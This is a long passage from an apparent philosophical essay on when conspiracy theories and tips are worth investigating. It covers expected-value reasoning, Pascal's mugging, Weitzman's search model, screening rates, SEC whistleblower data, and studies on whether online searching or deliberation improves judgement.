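Pigden rejects the conventional advice that people should neither believe nor investigate conspiracy theories. He treats that advice as a habit people could adopt, because they have more control over their habits of inquiry than over each belief. He grants that conspiracy theories are more likely to be false than true, but says the same of theories in general, since there are many possible theories and few true ones, and nobody concludes from this that people should stop theorising. In his view, refusing to investigate would make sense only if conspiracy theories were much more likely to be false than rival explanations without a conspiracy.

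Even if a lawyer thinks a rumour is 99 times as likely to be false as true, a good check can still be worth its price.

Pigden mainly argues that many conspiracy theories are true and important for citizens of a democracy to know about. A policy of refusing to investigate them would keep people from discovering these truths, and he thinks any policy that does this is irrational. That last premise is too strong, because anyone with limited time will miss some important truths whatever policy she follows. A reporter who spends a month investigating the council, for example, may miss a worse scandal at the hospital. A policy should be judged by whether the truths it misses outweigh the ones it leaves time to find. Pigden's claim that many conspiracy theories are true also relies on the broad definition, which counts the accepted histories of the Gunpowder Plot and the Holocaust as conspiracy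 theories.

Pigden anticipates this reply and considers a narrower policy of dismissing only theories that accuse a government of wrongdoing and contradict the official view. If the policy covers only one's own government, a woman whose neighbours are disappearing is not allowed to suspect her president, while foreigners with less evidence are. If it covers all governments, Amnesty International could not take up the case of a tortured prisoner whose jailers denied everything. Pigden also lists true theories that contradicted the official view until that view changed. One was that members of the Reagan administration were selling arms to Iran to fund the Contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. Another was that terrorism suspects were being kidnapped and tortured at the Bush administration's request.

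These cases give us good reason not to take an accused government's word for its innocence. They give us less reason to doubt independent experts, because a denial by the accused is not an expert finding, and Pigden does not show that recognised experts also rejected each of these theories.

His political argument is stronger. Most political crimes involve secret planning, so if nobody investigated or believed such allegations, everyone from bribe-taking legislators to the organisers of death squads would be safe. In the lawyer's case, an inquiry may also discourage other builders from offering bribes, and that benefit can be larger than the gain from exposing one bribe. If each inquiry prevented future harm worth 2 on average, the first accountant's check would be worth 3 instead of 1. But the lawyer could get this benefit without investigating every rumour, by auditing a few contracts at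 random so that no builder could count on being ignored.

Coady (2021) worries about how the term "conspiracy theory" affects people who report real plots. The main example in *Conspiracy theory as heresy* is Martha Mitchell, whose husband John was Richard Nixon's attorney general. When she accused him and other officials of conspiring, the White House organised a campaign to make her seem mentally ill. She was right, and a court later convicted her husband of several crimes, including conspiracy. Psychologists now call it the "Martha Mitchell effect" when a clinician mistakes a patient's true beliefs for delusions.

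Mitchell was married to one of the conspirators, so her testimony deserved far more attention than a stranger's guess. People who dismissed her as a conspiracy theorist ignored evidence they could have checked. Her case shows that a person's access to the facts should count for more than whether her claim is labelled a conspiracy theory. It does not show that such dismissals are usually mistaken, because a case like hers becomes famous only if the accuser turns out to be right.

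Waiting for the truth to come out also has a downside. The legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argue that government actions in open societies do not usually stay secret for long. Coady (2018), in *Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule on Conspiracy Theories*, replies that their own examples count against this. The Bush administration's illegal spying on Americans and the CIA's torture of prisoners at secret sites both stayed hidden for years, long enough to do great harm, and none of the conspirators had been punished. Late exposure reduces B. If the gain from exposing the bribe fell from 1,000 to 600 because the building was already finished, the lawyer's average gain from true positives would be 4.8, slightly less than the 4.95 she would lose from false ones, so a check that was worth making earlier would no longer be worthwhile.

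### False accusations and wasted effort

Coady compares conspiracy theories with scientific theories. Science produces many false theories, some of them harmful, and most people tolerate these to get the true ones. He thinks people should tolerate false conspiracy theories for the same reason.

The comparison leaves out the important fact that a conspiracy theory accuses somebody. A false theory about the orbit of Mercury harms nobody while astronomers are testing it. Some false scientific theories do hurt people, and Coady mentions the theories of race that classed whole groups as inferior. But conspiracy theories normally risk harming innocent people, so the calculation should include that risk from the start.

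Suppose the lawyer faced 1,000 rumours like the one about the builder and had the first accountant check them all. Ten would be true, and he would detect eight of those. He would also report bribery in about 50 of the 990 false cases, so she would suspend about six innocent people for every guilty one. The checks would cost 2,000 units and still produce a net gain of about 1,050, but only because L, the invented figure for the harm of a wrongful suspension, is fairly small. If that harm were 200 units instead of 100, the checks would be worth nothing. Doubling the false positive rate would have the same effect.

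The inquiry can also hurt innocent people, because news that an accountant is going through a councillor's affairs may damage her even if he later clears her. If this harm averages just over 1 unit for innocent councillors, about a hundredth of the harm of a wrongful suspension, the first accountant's check is no longer worthwhile. A discreet search of records the council already holds may therefore be justified when a public inquiry would not be.

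During the Black Death, many Christians believed that Jews were spreading the plague by poisoning wells (*The warped epistemology of conspiracy theories*, Blog of the APA, 2020), and mobs massacred Jewish communities. If the charge had been true, exposing it would have saved many lives, so believers could have said that B was enormous, but L was enormous too. Torturing suspects would not have been a useful check, because innocent people also confess under torture. If 90 per cent of both the innocent and the guilty confess, a confession has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of guilt.

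Wasted effort is a less dramatic harm but a more common one. The figure for c should include whatever the investigators would otherwise have achieved, and the time that the accused and their colleagues spend answering questions. Repeated inquiries waste more effort. If a second accountant would only go through the same records and make the same mistakes, paying for the second review would achieve almost nothing, however serious the allegation is.

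### Inflated stakes

In the rule, a large enough B can make up for any p above zero, and people can exploit this. Suppose someone announces that a secret group is about to do a trillion units of harm, and that an inquiry could prevent it. The lawyer thinks the claim has only a one in a billion chance of being true. With the first accountant's accuracy, the check would still seem to be worth 793, compared with 1 for the check on the builder. If she gave the claim an even lower probability, the person making it could name a larger harm.

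Philosophers know this problem as Pascal's mugging. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced it in 2007, and Nick Bostrom turned it into a dialogue, *Pascal's mugging* (2009). An unarmed mugger who claims to have magical powers tries to talk the mathematician Blaise Pascal out of his wallet. Pascal always maximises expected utility, which he measures in happy days of life. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) retells the story with an offer of 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for the wallet. If Pascal thinks the mugger has one chance in 10 quadrillion of keeping his word, the offer is worth 100 happy days on average. That is more than the wallet is worth to him, so he hands it over.

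The problem can arise without magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour's mugger appeals to research on threats to human survival and on how much humanity could achieve if it lasts. Someone who says that plotters are preparing to wipe out humanity can cite similar stakes.

Many inflated claims fail a simple test because B is the gain from acting, not the size of the alleged harm. If a secret group controlled every government, court and newspaper, a town council that found out could probably do nothing about it, so B would be close to zero even though the alleged harm is vast.

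L often grows along with B. One example is the theory that officials are hiding that a vaccine kills many people. Ending vaccination would save many lives if this were true, but cause many deaths if the vaccine were safe and effective. If B and L were both 1,000, a 1 per cent prior and a check with a 5 per cent false positive rate would give an average gain of 8 and an average loss of 49.5. Nobody should stop a vaccination programme because of such a check. Even if the check were free, it would need a false positive rate below about 0.8 per cent to be worth doing.

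These two points do not deal with every case, and philosophers have proposed more general remedies. One is to lower p as the stakes rise. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a version based on how few people can be in a position to decide the fate of huge numbers of others. In his version, the prior for a claim that one person has power over N lives should fall roughly in proportion to N. Multiplying the stakes by 1,000 then divides the probability by 1,000, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number. Conspiracy theories often deserve a penalty for a more ordinary reason, which is that larger plots tend to need more people and leave more traces. But this does not justify an exact formula, because a few people might be able to do enormous damage.

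The penalty can also be too severe. *Pascal's Muggle* imagines a stranger who offers to save an astronomical number of lives for $5, then snaps his fingers and makes a giant silhouette appear. Someone whose prior was small enough would have to keep believing that the offer was bogus, whatever the stranger did next. A penalty proportional to the stakes is milder, because strong evidence can still overcome it.

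Another remedy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, or to cap how much any outcome can count. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that every such remedy has drawbacks. Someone certain to win a prize might be offered a series of trades, each of which lowers the chance of winning by 0.1 per cent of its current value and makes the prize ten times as large. Each trade looks good, but after about 27,600 of them the person has only one chance in a trillion of winning anything.

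Beckstead and Thomas think all three possible responses are hard to accept. A person can accept the final gamble, which they call recklessness. She can refuse one of the trades along the way, giving up an enormous possible gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, which they call timidity. Or she can say that every trade is an improvement but the last position is not better than the first, which means denying that "better than" is transitive.

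A council that ignores one-in-a-billion claims is timid in this sense, but that is probably acceptable. Its estimates of such tiny probabilities are unreliable anyway. Someone who writes "one in a billion" could easily have written "one in a trillion", which would make the expected gain 1,000 times smaller. In Russell's dialogue, Pascal's friend Arnauld advises him to allow for such mistakes in his calculations, and they discuss how far this would help him plan for future muggings.

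The person making the claim should also not set B. People can name a large number whether or not their theory is true, so the number is hardly evidence. The lawyer can estimate the stakes from things she can verify, such as the value of the land and what the council could recover. If an enormous B comes only from the theory itself, she can ask for evidence of the stakes before spending anything to investigate the rest of the theory.

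### When nobody can give a probability

The rule needs a value for p, and people often have no good way to find one. Tsapos considers decision rules they could use instead that require no probabilities. She applies these rules to believing a conspiracy theory, or at least committing to it, but not to investigating one.

Her first case concerns the amateur detectives who have spent years on the murder of Olof Palme. For them, belief has social rewards and penalties as well as being true or false. The best outcome is to be the first to solve the puzzle. Next comes being reasonable and not misled, then being duped by the conspirators, and the worst is being known as a crazy conspiracy theorist. Her second case is a feminist who is considering the theory that men conspire to keep women oppressed, and who might use it to undermine men's power. Tsapos gives the outcomes these illustrative values:

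| Case and choice | Theory true | Theory false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detective believes | 50 | −10 |
| Detective does not believe | −2 | 10 |
| Feminist believes | 50 | 30 |
| Feminist does not believe | −10 | −2 |

*Maximax*, a rule that suits an optimist, means choosing the option with the best possible outcome. By this rule the detective should believe, because the best outcome of believing is worth 50 and the best outcome otherwise is worth 10.

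*Maximin* means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under this rule, the detective should not believe, because the worst outcome of not believing is −2 and the worst outcome of believing is −10. Maximax and maximin need only a ranking of the outcomes, while the other two rules need numbers.

*Minimax regret* compares each outcome with the best one available in the same circumstances. If the detective believes the theory and it is false, he gets −10 when he could have had 10, a regret of 20. If he does not believe it and it is true, his regret is 52. Believing is the minimax regret choice because its largest possible regret is smaller.

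The *Hurwicz* rule compromises between optimism and pessimism by giving one weight to an option's best outcome and the remaining weight to its worst. With a weight of 0.7 on the best outcome, believing scores 32 for the detective and not believing scores 6.4. Tsapos gets 1.6 for not believing because she puts the 0.7 on the outcome where the theory is true instead of on the better outcome. Believing scores higher in both calculations.

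All four rules favour belief in the feminist's case, but their agreement shows little. The values make belief better whether the theory is true or false, so any sensible rule would favour belief. Tsapos says her account is mainly descriptive. It may explain why an intelligent person commits herself to a theory, but the status or political influence a belief brings does not make it more likely to be true.

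Applied to the council's decision, the same rules give worrying answers. Averaging over the first accountant's possible mistakes, the lawyer's options are worth:

| Option | Rumour true | Rumour false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act without checking | 1,000 | −100 |
| Check first | 798 | −7 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

She should suspend the councillors at once under maximax, minimax regret, and the Hurwicz rule with a weight of 0.7. Under maximin she should do nothing, and she would never check anything that was safe to ignore. With these numbers, none of the four rules leads her to check first. The first three also make inflated stakes more dangerous, because they don't use probabilities, so a small probability can't offset a huge B.

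She can usually do better by working out how high p would have to be to justify investigating, then asking whether it is plausibly that high. The first accountant's check is worthwhile if p is between about 0.9 and 31 per cent, so being confident that p is between 2 and 20 per cent is enough for her to go ahead.

If her range ran from 0.1 to 5 per cent, the check would be well worth making at the top of the range but not at the bottom. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs, given the plausible existing theories of how they should choose. The lawyer may do best to start by narrowing the range in some easy way, such as finding out how many similar rumours about councils have proved true.

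## How should limited attention be divided among many claims?

The rule for a single claim compares checking it with not checking it. Someone with many claims and a fixed number of hours also has to compare the checks with one another, because even a worthwhile check can take hours that would be better spent on another. The simplest way is to divide the average gain from each check by the hours it takes.

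### Gain per hour

Suppose five rumours have reached the council's lawyer and she has 35 hours this week to check them. The numbers below are invented. For simplicity, her checks are always accurate, so the average gain from checking a rumour is the probability that it is true multiplied by the gain if it is true.

| Rumour | Probability | Gain if true | Hours | Average gain | Gain per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
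| The builder faked safety tests at a school | 2% | 2,000 | 10 | 40 | 4 |
| A gardener claims false overtime | 30% | 20 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| The builder bribed councillors | 1% | 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Staff sold the missing park benches | 50% | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Someone rigged the mayor's election | 0.01% | 50,000 | 100 | 5 | 0.05 |

Working from the top, she can check the first three rumours in 33 hours, for an average gain of 56. If she took the most probable rumours first, she would check the benches, the overtime and the safety tests, for an average gain of 47, and then have too little time left for the bribe. If she started with the most serious allegation, she would spend the whole week on the election without finishing it.

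She can also use the last column to decide when to stop. If an hour of her ordinary legal work is worth 0.3 to the council, she shouldn't investigate the benches, even in a week when she has time to spare.

The ranking can go wrong when one check would use up much of the available time. Suppose someone has 10 hours. A six-hour check that gains 12 has a better hourly rate than either of two five-hour checks that gain 9 each, but doing both five-hour checks gains 18. This problem hardly matters for someone with hundreds of short checks to choose from. Urgency matters more. If the builder is about to clear out his files, the lawyer may have to look into the bribe first, since the other checks can wait a week.

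### When to stop searching

In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) solved a related problem that has become the standard model of costly search. The searcher, Pandora, faces several closed boxes, each containing a prize of unknown size. She knows the odds of each prize size for every box, pays a fee to open one, and keeps only the best prize she finds. She must decide which box to open next and when to stop.

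Weitzman's solution gives each box a reservation price, which is the size of a guaranteed prize that would leave the searcher indifferent between keeping it and paying to open the box in the hope of something better. She should always open the closed box with the highest reservation price, and stop once her best prize so far exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed.

The formula is short if a box holds a prize R with probability p and is otherwise empty, costs c to open, and reveals its contents at once. With a guaranteed prize z already in hand, opening the box gains her R − z with probability p. That is just worth the fee when p(R − z) = c, so:

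reservation price = R − c/p

Suppose a newspaper needs one lead story for Sunday. One candidate has a 50 per cent chance of being confirmed and would be worth 100, while the other has a 10 per cent chance and would be worth 500. Each costs 10 to check, so checking either one alone yields 40 on average after that cost. But the editor should check the less likely story first because its reservation price is 400, compared with 80 for the other. A story's reservation price is how much a fallback story would have to be worth for checking to just break even. Checking the less likely story first yields 76 on average, against 75 for the reverse order. If she confirms the big story, she can skip the other check, but if she confirmed the small one first, she would still want to check the big one.

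Weitzman's own example is a firm choosing which of two technologies to develop first. One is cheaper and quicker to develop and has a much higher expected value, but the firm should start with the other, which has a 20 per cent chance of a very large saving and otherwise yields nothing. The advantage is again tiny, 56.3 against 55.9. *Recent Developments in Pandora’s Box Problem* (2023) explains, for a similar case, that a searcher who opens the safer box first will want to open the risky one next whatever she finds, so the first result does not help her decide what to do.

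Weitzman concludes that options with a low probability and a high payoff should be "prime candidates for early investigation", which seems to favour looking early at unlikely but important conspiracy theories. The conclusion depends on the searcher keeping only her best find. That roughly describes a newspaper with one front page, but not the council's lawyer, because she gains from every true rumour she confirms, and confirming one is no reason to stop.

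A detective with one murder to solve fits the model better. Every correct answer is worth the same to him, so by the formula he should start with the theory that has the highest probability per hour of work. A theory with a 10 per cent chance of being true that takes 5 hours to check should come before one with a 30 per cent chance that takes 30 hours.

The model leaves out other things that matter to investigators, and Weitzman warned that his rule does not extend easily to cases where its assumptions fail. He assumed that opening one box gives no information about what is in another. But if the lawyer finds that the builder faked the safety tests, the rumour that he also bribed councillors becomes more likely and should move up her list. Weitzman also assumed that there is no deadline and that a searcher who starts on a box has to finish it. But reporters drop most bad leads after a few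 phone calls, and much of the skill in handling a long queue is dropping them quickly.

### A quick screen before a slow check

Suppose an investigator has 200 hours and 1,000 claims to choose from, 10 of which are true. A proper check takes ten hours, so she can check 20 claims. If she picks them at random, on average 0.2 of them will be true. She would need about five times as many hours to expect a single true claim.

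Suppose instead that she first spends six minutes screening each claim, which takes 100 hours, or half her time. Of the 10 true claims, 8 pass the screen, as do about 50 of the 990 false ones, so about 14 per cent of the claims that pass are true. In the remaining 100 hours she can check 10 of these and will find 1.4 true claims on average, about seven times as many as she would without the screen.

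This is a very good screen. It is about as accurate as the accountant's check of the council's records, which is a lot to expect from six minutes' reading. A worse screen gives much poorer results:

| Claims that pass the screen | Share of these that are true | True claims reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No screen, 20 random checks | 1% | 0.2 |
| 8 true, 50 false | 14% | 1.4 |
| 8 true, 200 false | 4% | 0.4 |
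| 8 true, 392 false | 2% | 0.2 |
| 5 true, 495 false | 1% | 0.1 |

The last row shows what she would get by tossing a coin for each claim. Because the screen takes half her hours, it has to double the share of true claims among those she investigates for her to find as many as she would without it. Passing the screen therefore needs a likelihood ratio of about 2. A few features that are visible at the start, such as whether the claim comes from someone with first-hand access, might be enough to reach that low ratio.

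She could also find more true claims by using the good screen on fewer claims. If she screens all 1,000, 58 pass, but she has time to check only 10 of them, and on average 1.4 of those are true. If she instead screened 294 claims picked at random, which would take about 29 hours, about 17 would pass and she would have time to check them all. On average, 2.4 of those would be true.

Scoring the claims may work better still. She could read all 1,000, give each a score instead of a pass or a fail, and check the ten with the highest scores. Those ten might include 4 of the 10 true claims. A newsroom with more leads than reporters is therefore better off ranking the leads than sorting them into plausible and implausible.

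Most of the true claims go unchecked even with the good screen. In the original plan, the investigator wrongly rejects 2 true claims, checks 1.4 on average, and leaves about 6.6 waiting among those that passed the screen. She should not then assign the same probability to every unchecked claim, because about 0.2 per cent of the rejected claims are true, compared with 14 per cent of those still waiting. An office that closes both groups with the same form letter loses this distinction.

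The screen's mistakes are hard to discover. If she later fully checked 10 randomly chosen rejected claims, she would have only about a 2 per cent chance of finding a true one. A careless screener could therefore go unnoticed for years.

### The rule that always says no

Someone who called all 1,000 claims false without reading them would be right 990 times, an accuracy of 99 per cent, but would find none of the 10 true claims. The investigator's six-minute screen is right about 948 times, or 95 per cent. Overall accuracy is a bad way to judge a screener when true claims are rare, because almost the whole score comes from the false ones.

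Scott Alexander's *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes people who stop checking because the answer is almost always the same. One is a security guard in a building that is hardly ever robbed, who stops investigating noises because they always turn out to be the wind. He is right 99.9 per cent of the time, but his employer could replace him with a rock labelled "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS". Another is a sceptic who used to research strange claims before debunking them. After a hundred debunkings, she skips the research and condemns anything that sounds weird. She is right about nearly everything, including hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin as treatments for Covid. But she condemns fluvoxamine just as fiercely, and Alexander considers that a mistake.

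The guard may be more useful than Alexander suggests, because a burglar who sees someone in the booth may go elsewhere. But this deterrent only works while burglars believe the guard would look up.

Alexander also explains how such people get promoted. On an imaginary island, a volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting in any year. Honest experts sometimes report that the lava looks odd, and the queen punishes them when nothing happens. Their rivals secretly follow a rock that reads "THE VOLCANO IS NOT ERUPTING", and she promotes them for being confident and right. After 500 years, all her advisers follow the rock, and none of them warns her before the volcano erupts. At those odds, an adviser who predicts no eruption every year for 30 years has a 97 per cent chance of being right every time.

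Experts who reject conspiracy theories only because such theories are nearly always false can also make other people overconfident. Suppose someone already thinks a theory is 99.9 per cent likely to be false, and then hears several experts reject it. She might raise her confidence to 99.999 per cent. But if the experts relied only on the base rate, they have told her nothing new, and Alexander says she should have stayed at 99.9.

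An employer can guard against this by scoring screeners separately on the share of true claims and the share of false claims they pass. The investigator's screen passes 80 per cent of true claims and 5 per cent of false ones, while the rock passes none of either. The employer could measure the first share without waiting years for a real case by adding old allegations that proved true to the queue, with the names changed, and counting how many the screener passes.

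### Rejecting most claims at a glance

Some people have good reason to behave rather like the rock. In a later post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who gets emails every day from cranks. Some write about quantum mechanics or AI, and others think they have settled whether P equals NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Aaronson says he cannot write 25,000 words on why each of them is wrong, so "as a matter of survival" he has to rely on the quick impression that a person seems like an idiot.

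A hypothetical example shows how strong Aaronson's position is. If he received ten such emails a day and spent six minutes on each, they would take 365 hours a year. If 1 in 100,000 were right, finding it would take about 10,000 hours of reading over 27 years. The world might also lose little if he deleted a correct proof, because the sender could show it to other experts, but not if all of them were deleting such emails too.

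Aaronson and Alexander agree more than this may suggest. Alexander answers that he never meant to tell people to distrust experts, who he thinks are right remarkably often. He says people can ignore conspiracy theories they don't believe, and should ask whether they need an opinion at all, since nobody needs to be sure whether a lone gunman killed President Kennedy. The guard is at fault because his employer pays him to find the rare robber, but nobody pays Aaronson to vet strangers' proofs, so he can reasonably skip most of them. He would mislead people only if he let them think he had examined each one and found the error.

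Ross gives a more general defence in *When to Dismiss Conspiracy Theories Out of Hand*. Any body of evidence is logically consistent with infinitely many theories, and nobody could investigate them all. Investigators therefore consider only theories that reach some threshold of plausibility, a point Ross takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton. We still learn from their investigations. Nobody has investigated whether the CIA is plotting to murder Ross, but Ross is still justified in denying it.

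This is clearly right about theories with nothing in their favour, but it is less helpful for choosing among claims that have some support. Ross says that a theory which reaches the threshold should be investigated, but 58 claims passed the six-minute screen and the investigator had time for 10. The right threshold depends on how many hours she has, and it would fall if she had an assistant. She should also rank claims by more than their plausibility. In the lawyer's list, the rumour about the safety tests came first with a 2 per cent chance of being true, and the one about the benches came fourth with a 50 per cent chance.

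Ross also thinks that reporters' silence about a theory can justify rejecting it. Reporters say that Al-Qaeda carried out the 9/11 attacks, but not that George W. Bush deliberately let them happen. If that idea deserved to be taken seriously, they would have a duty to the public to mention it, so by leaving it out they imply that it is not true. This argument's strength depends on why reporters are silent. It is strong for 9/11, because so many people have searched for evidence of an inside job. But every newsroom may have ignored an obscure claim by applying the same quick rule, and then their silence gives no reason to reject it beyond its low prior.

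### How a tip line sorts its mail

Some public bodies have to deal with large numbers of allegations. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals in the fiscal year ending September 2025. That was nearly 19 per cent more than the year before, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

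The SEC files or closes far fewer cases than it receives tips. Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results Emphasizing Focus on Fraud* (2026) reports that the SEC filed 456 enforcement actions that year. Of these, 303 were "standalone" actions rather than follow-on proceedings, which rest on an existing conviction or court order. The SEC also closed 1,095 matters without any action, a figure it had not disclosed in previous years. Adding those to the standalone actions gives about 1,400 outcomes, or one for every 38 tips, complaints and referrals. Roughly one outcome in five was an enforcement action.

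These ratios are only a rough measure of how selective the SEC is, because several tips can concern the same company, some investigations begin without a tip, and many cases take longer than a year. They also don't measure what share of tips were true, since the SEC may close a matter because the evidence is too weak to win in court, even if the suspicion was correct. Its report on the whistleblower programme for the year does not include the number of tips that staff pursued or substantiated.

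That report, the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), does show that two people sent about 12,000 of the roughly 27,000 whistleblower tips the programme received. The same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before. At six minutes each, reading 12,000 tips would take 1,200 hours. Prolific senders can also distort a base rate. If 150 of the 27,000 tips were true and none of those came from these two people, the share of true tips would be 0.6 per cent with their tips included and 1 per cent without them.

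A sender's record is therefore an easy way to screen tips. If someone's last 6,000 tips had all come to nothing, a clerk could sensibly put the next one at the bottom of the pile. Refusing ever to read it would be a fairly small version of the guard's mistake.

The SEC also uses money to influence what people send. Whistleblowers whose information leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million can receive 10 to 30 per cent of what the government collects. The information must be original, meaning it comes from the whistleblower's own knowledge or analysis. In fiscal 2025 the SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people and denied awards to 275. It also reduced eight awards because the whistleblower had waited too long to report, which can make evidence harder to obtain and let legal deadlines pass.

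People can also misuse the reward system. The SEC can permanently ban anyone who makes three or more frivolous claims for an award, for example by claiming credit for a case that had no real connection to their tip. It banned five people in fiscal 2025, saying that frivolous claims drain resources and delay good ones. Sending thousands of tips is not by itself grounds for this ban.

Choosing among cases continues after an investigation begins. The SEC's enforcement manual has a section on ranking investigations and allocating resources, followed by one on quarterly reviews. A regular review lets managers drop a case that looks worse than it did at the start, an option Weitzman's Pandora did not have once she had paid for a box.

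In the latest figures, there are fewer cases and larger rewards. The SEC filed 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, 235 of them standalone, according to its press release (SEC, 2026). *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* lists 65 awards worth more than $158 million (Smoak, 2026). A fall in enforcement actions is not evidence that tips have become less accurate, because the number also depends on staffing and on which offences the agency chooses to pursue.

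### Why tips are not like conspiracy theories

The SEC's record provides little evidence of how often conspiracy theories are true. Many tips do not allege a conspiracy, since a broker can commit fraud alone. Those that do are usually not conspiracy theories in the sense used here, because no recognised expert or investigator has yet rejected them; a tip about a company's accounts, for example, may be the first report of the matter.

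Tips also tend to be easier to check. The SEC's programme exists to encourage "specific, timely and credible information", according to the SEC's *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown*. A useful tip might name the company, the transactions and the people who approved them, and staff can often ring the sender for more detail. In several cases that earned awards, whistleblowers met investigators repeatedly, explained complicated transactions or pointed out key witnesses and documents. A theory that spreads online often has no identifiable author to ring, and most people repeating it know only what they have read.

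An investigator has more independent evidence if three employees separately report the same false invoice than if thousands of people share one post.

Newsrooms and other bodies that deal with public theories can still borrow from the tip line by first reading claims from people who have original information. Under this rule, Martha Mitchell, who was married to one of the Watergate conspirators, would have been heard early. The rule would be less fair to people who work things out from published records, so it would be better to copy the SEC's, which accepts independent analysis as well as inside knowledge.

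## How well do people do when they check for themselves?

The accountant in the council example wrongly reports bribery in 5 per cent of the cases where there was none. People who check news stories online make this kind of mistake far more often, so their checks can be worthless. Researchers have tested whether it helps to search online, think for longer or talk to an AI system.

### Searching online

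*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments run in the United States between late 2019 and late 2021. The researchers chose popular articles from mainstream and low-quality news sites and usually sent them to participants within three days of publication. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and their most common rating counted as the right answer. The researchers told some participants to search online before judging an article. In three of the experiments, the same people judged an article before and after searching.

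In the first experiment, searching raised the share of false or misleading articles that people rated as true from about 30 to 36 per cent. The other four had similar results:

| Experiment | Comparison | Change for false articles | Change for true articles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Searchers and non-searchers | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
| 2 | Same people before and after | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
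| 3 | Same people, articles at least three months old | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | Same people, articles about Covid | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5 | Searchers and non-searchers, using Google | +10.7 | +15 |

Searching mostly made people more likely to believe whatever they were reading. In the second experiment, 17.6 per cent of those who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching. Only 5.8 per cent of those who had wrongly called it true changed their answer to false.

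Whether searching helps on balance depends on how many of the claims are false. If searching had the same effects on 1,000 conspiracy theories as it had on articles in the first experiment, and 10 of the theories were true, searching would lead the average person to believe about 56 more false theories and less than one more true one. Suppose a searcher accepts 85 per cent of true claims and 36 per cent of false ones. Her verdict of "true" then has a likelihood ratio of about 2.4, which raises a prior of 1 per cent to only 2.3 per cent, so the council's lawyer would do better to ignore it.

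Aslett and colleagues think the problem is partly what search engines return. In their fifth experiment, a browser plug-in recorded participants' Google results. People who searched about a false article saw at least one unreliable news site 38 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for true articles. The results also depended heavily on the search terms. For a misleading article that warned of an "engineered famine", 63 per cent of searches that included "engineered" returned an unreliable site, while none of those that used "famine" without "engineered" did, probably because reliable outlets don't use the phrase. Many conspiracy theories also have their own vocabulary, so someone who searches for a believer's phrase may mostly find pages written by believers.

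People who saw only very reliable sites were no more likely to believe a false article than people who did not search. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the people who got bad results may have differed in other ways. For example, those with weaker digital skills were more likely to search by pasting in the article's headline or address, and those searches returned unreliable sites much more often.

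Some of the participants' mistakes are also debatable, because the fact-checkers often disagreed. Their agreement score was 0.42, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Aslett and colleagues repeated the analysis using only articles whose rating would stay the same if one fact-checker changed their mind. Searching still increased belief in false articles, but in two of four experiments the effect was no longer statistically significant.

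In *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025), Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues argue that how people search matters more than whether they do. They reanalysed the searches from the fifth experiment and found that people who reached the right answer had made slightly more searches than those who did not, an average of 1.8 compared with 1.5, and had borrowed fewer words from the headline. In their own experiment, 200 people each used a search engine to judge one misleading article. About 59 per cent recognised it as misleading, 31 per cent believed it and the rest could not decide.

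Most participants also saw a search tip, such as using their own words, but the tips did not significantly improve the quality of the sites they found. Of those advised to read all the search results before writing a query, 78 per cent got the right answer, compared with 60 per cent of those who saw no tip. The groups were small and the researchers did not test this difference, so it may be due to chance. Everyone in the experiment searched, so the results cannot show whether searching made people more or less accurate.

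*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports a more encouraging result. After searching online, 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible, and the average score for content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The subject alone cannot explain why this result differs from that of Aslett and colleagues, whose fourth experiment was also about Covid. Searching evidently helps in some conditions, but it may not help in others.

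### Thinking for longer

In *Does deliberation decrease belief in conspiracies?*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook tested whether people do better when they think more carefully. They ran two online experiments with about 1,000 people each. Participants read official explanations and conspiracy theories about events such as the death of Princess Diana. To stop one group from thinking much, the researchers made them memorise a pattern of dots and answer before a deadline. The other group could take as long as they liked.

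The researchers measured the gap between people's agreement with official explanations and their agreement with conspiracy theories. In the first experiment, which used famous theories, extra thinking made no clear difference to this gap. The second used less familiar theories, such as the claim that environmental extremists blew up the Deepwater Horizon oil rig. In that experiment, the gap was 0.16 standard deviations wider in favour of official explanations among people who had time to think (95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.26). This benefit is small, and the evidence for it is not very strong. When the researchers compared the same people's hurried and unhurried answers, they found a benefit in the first experiment but not in the second.

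In the second experiment, the benefit was limited to the people most and least inclined to suspect conspiracies in general. Time to think seems to have made the suspicious people a little more accurate, though the researchers had expected that it might push them further towards conspiracy theories.

Some participants read a list of supposed problems with the official account instead of a complete conspiracy theory. One item about Diana's death was that the ambulance took 26 minutes to reach the hospital. Extra thinking did not significantly help people tell these lists from official explanations in either experiment. This is not surprising, since judging the 26 minutes requires knowing how French ambulance crews treat a patient in shock, and people can't learn that just by thinking longer.

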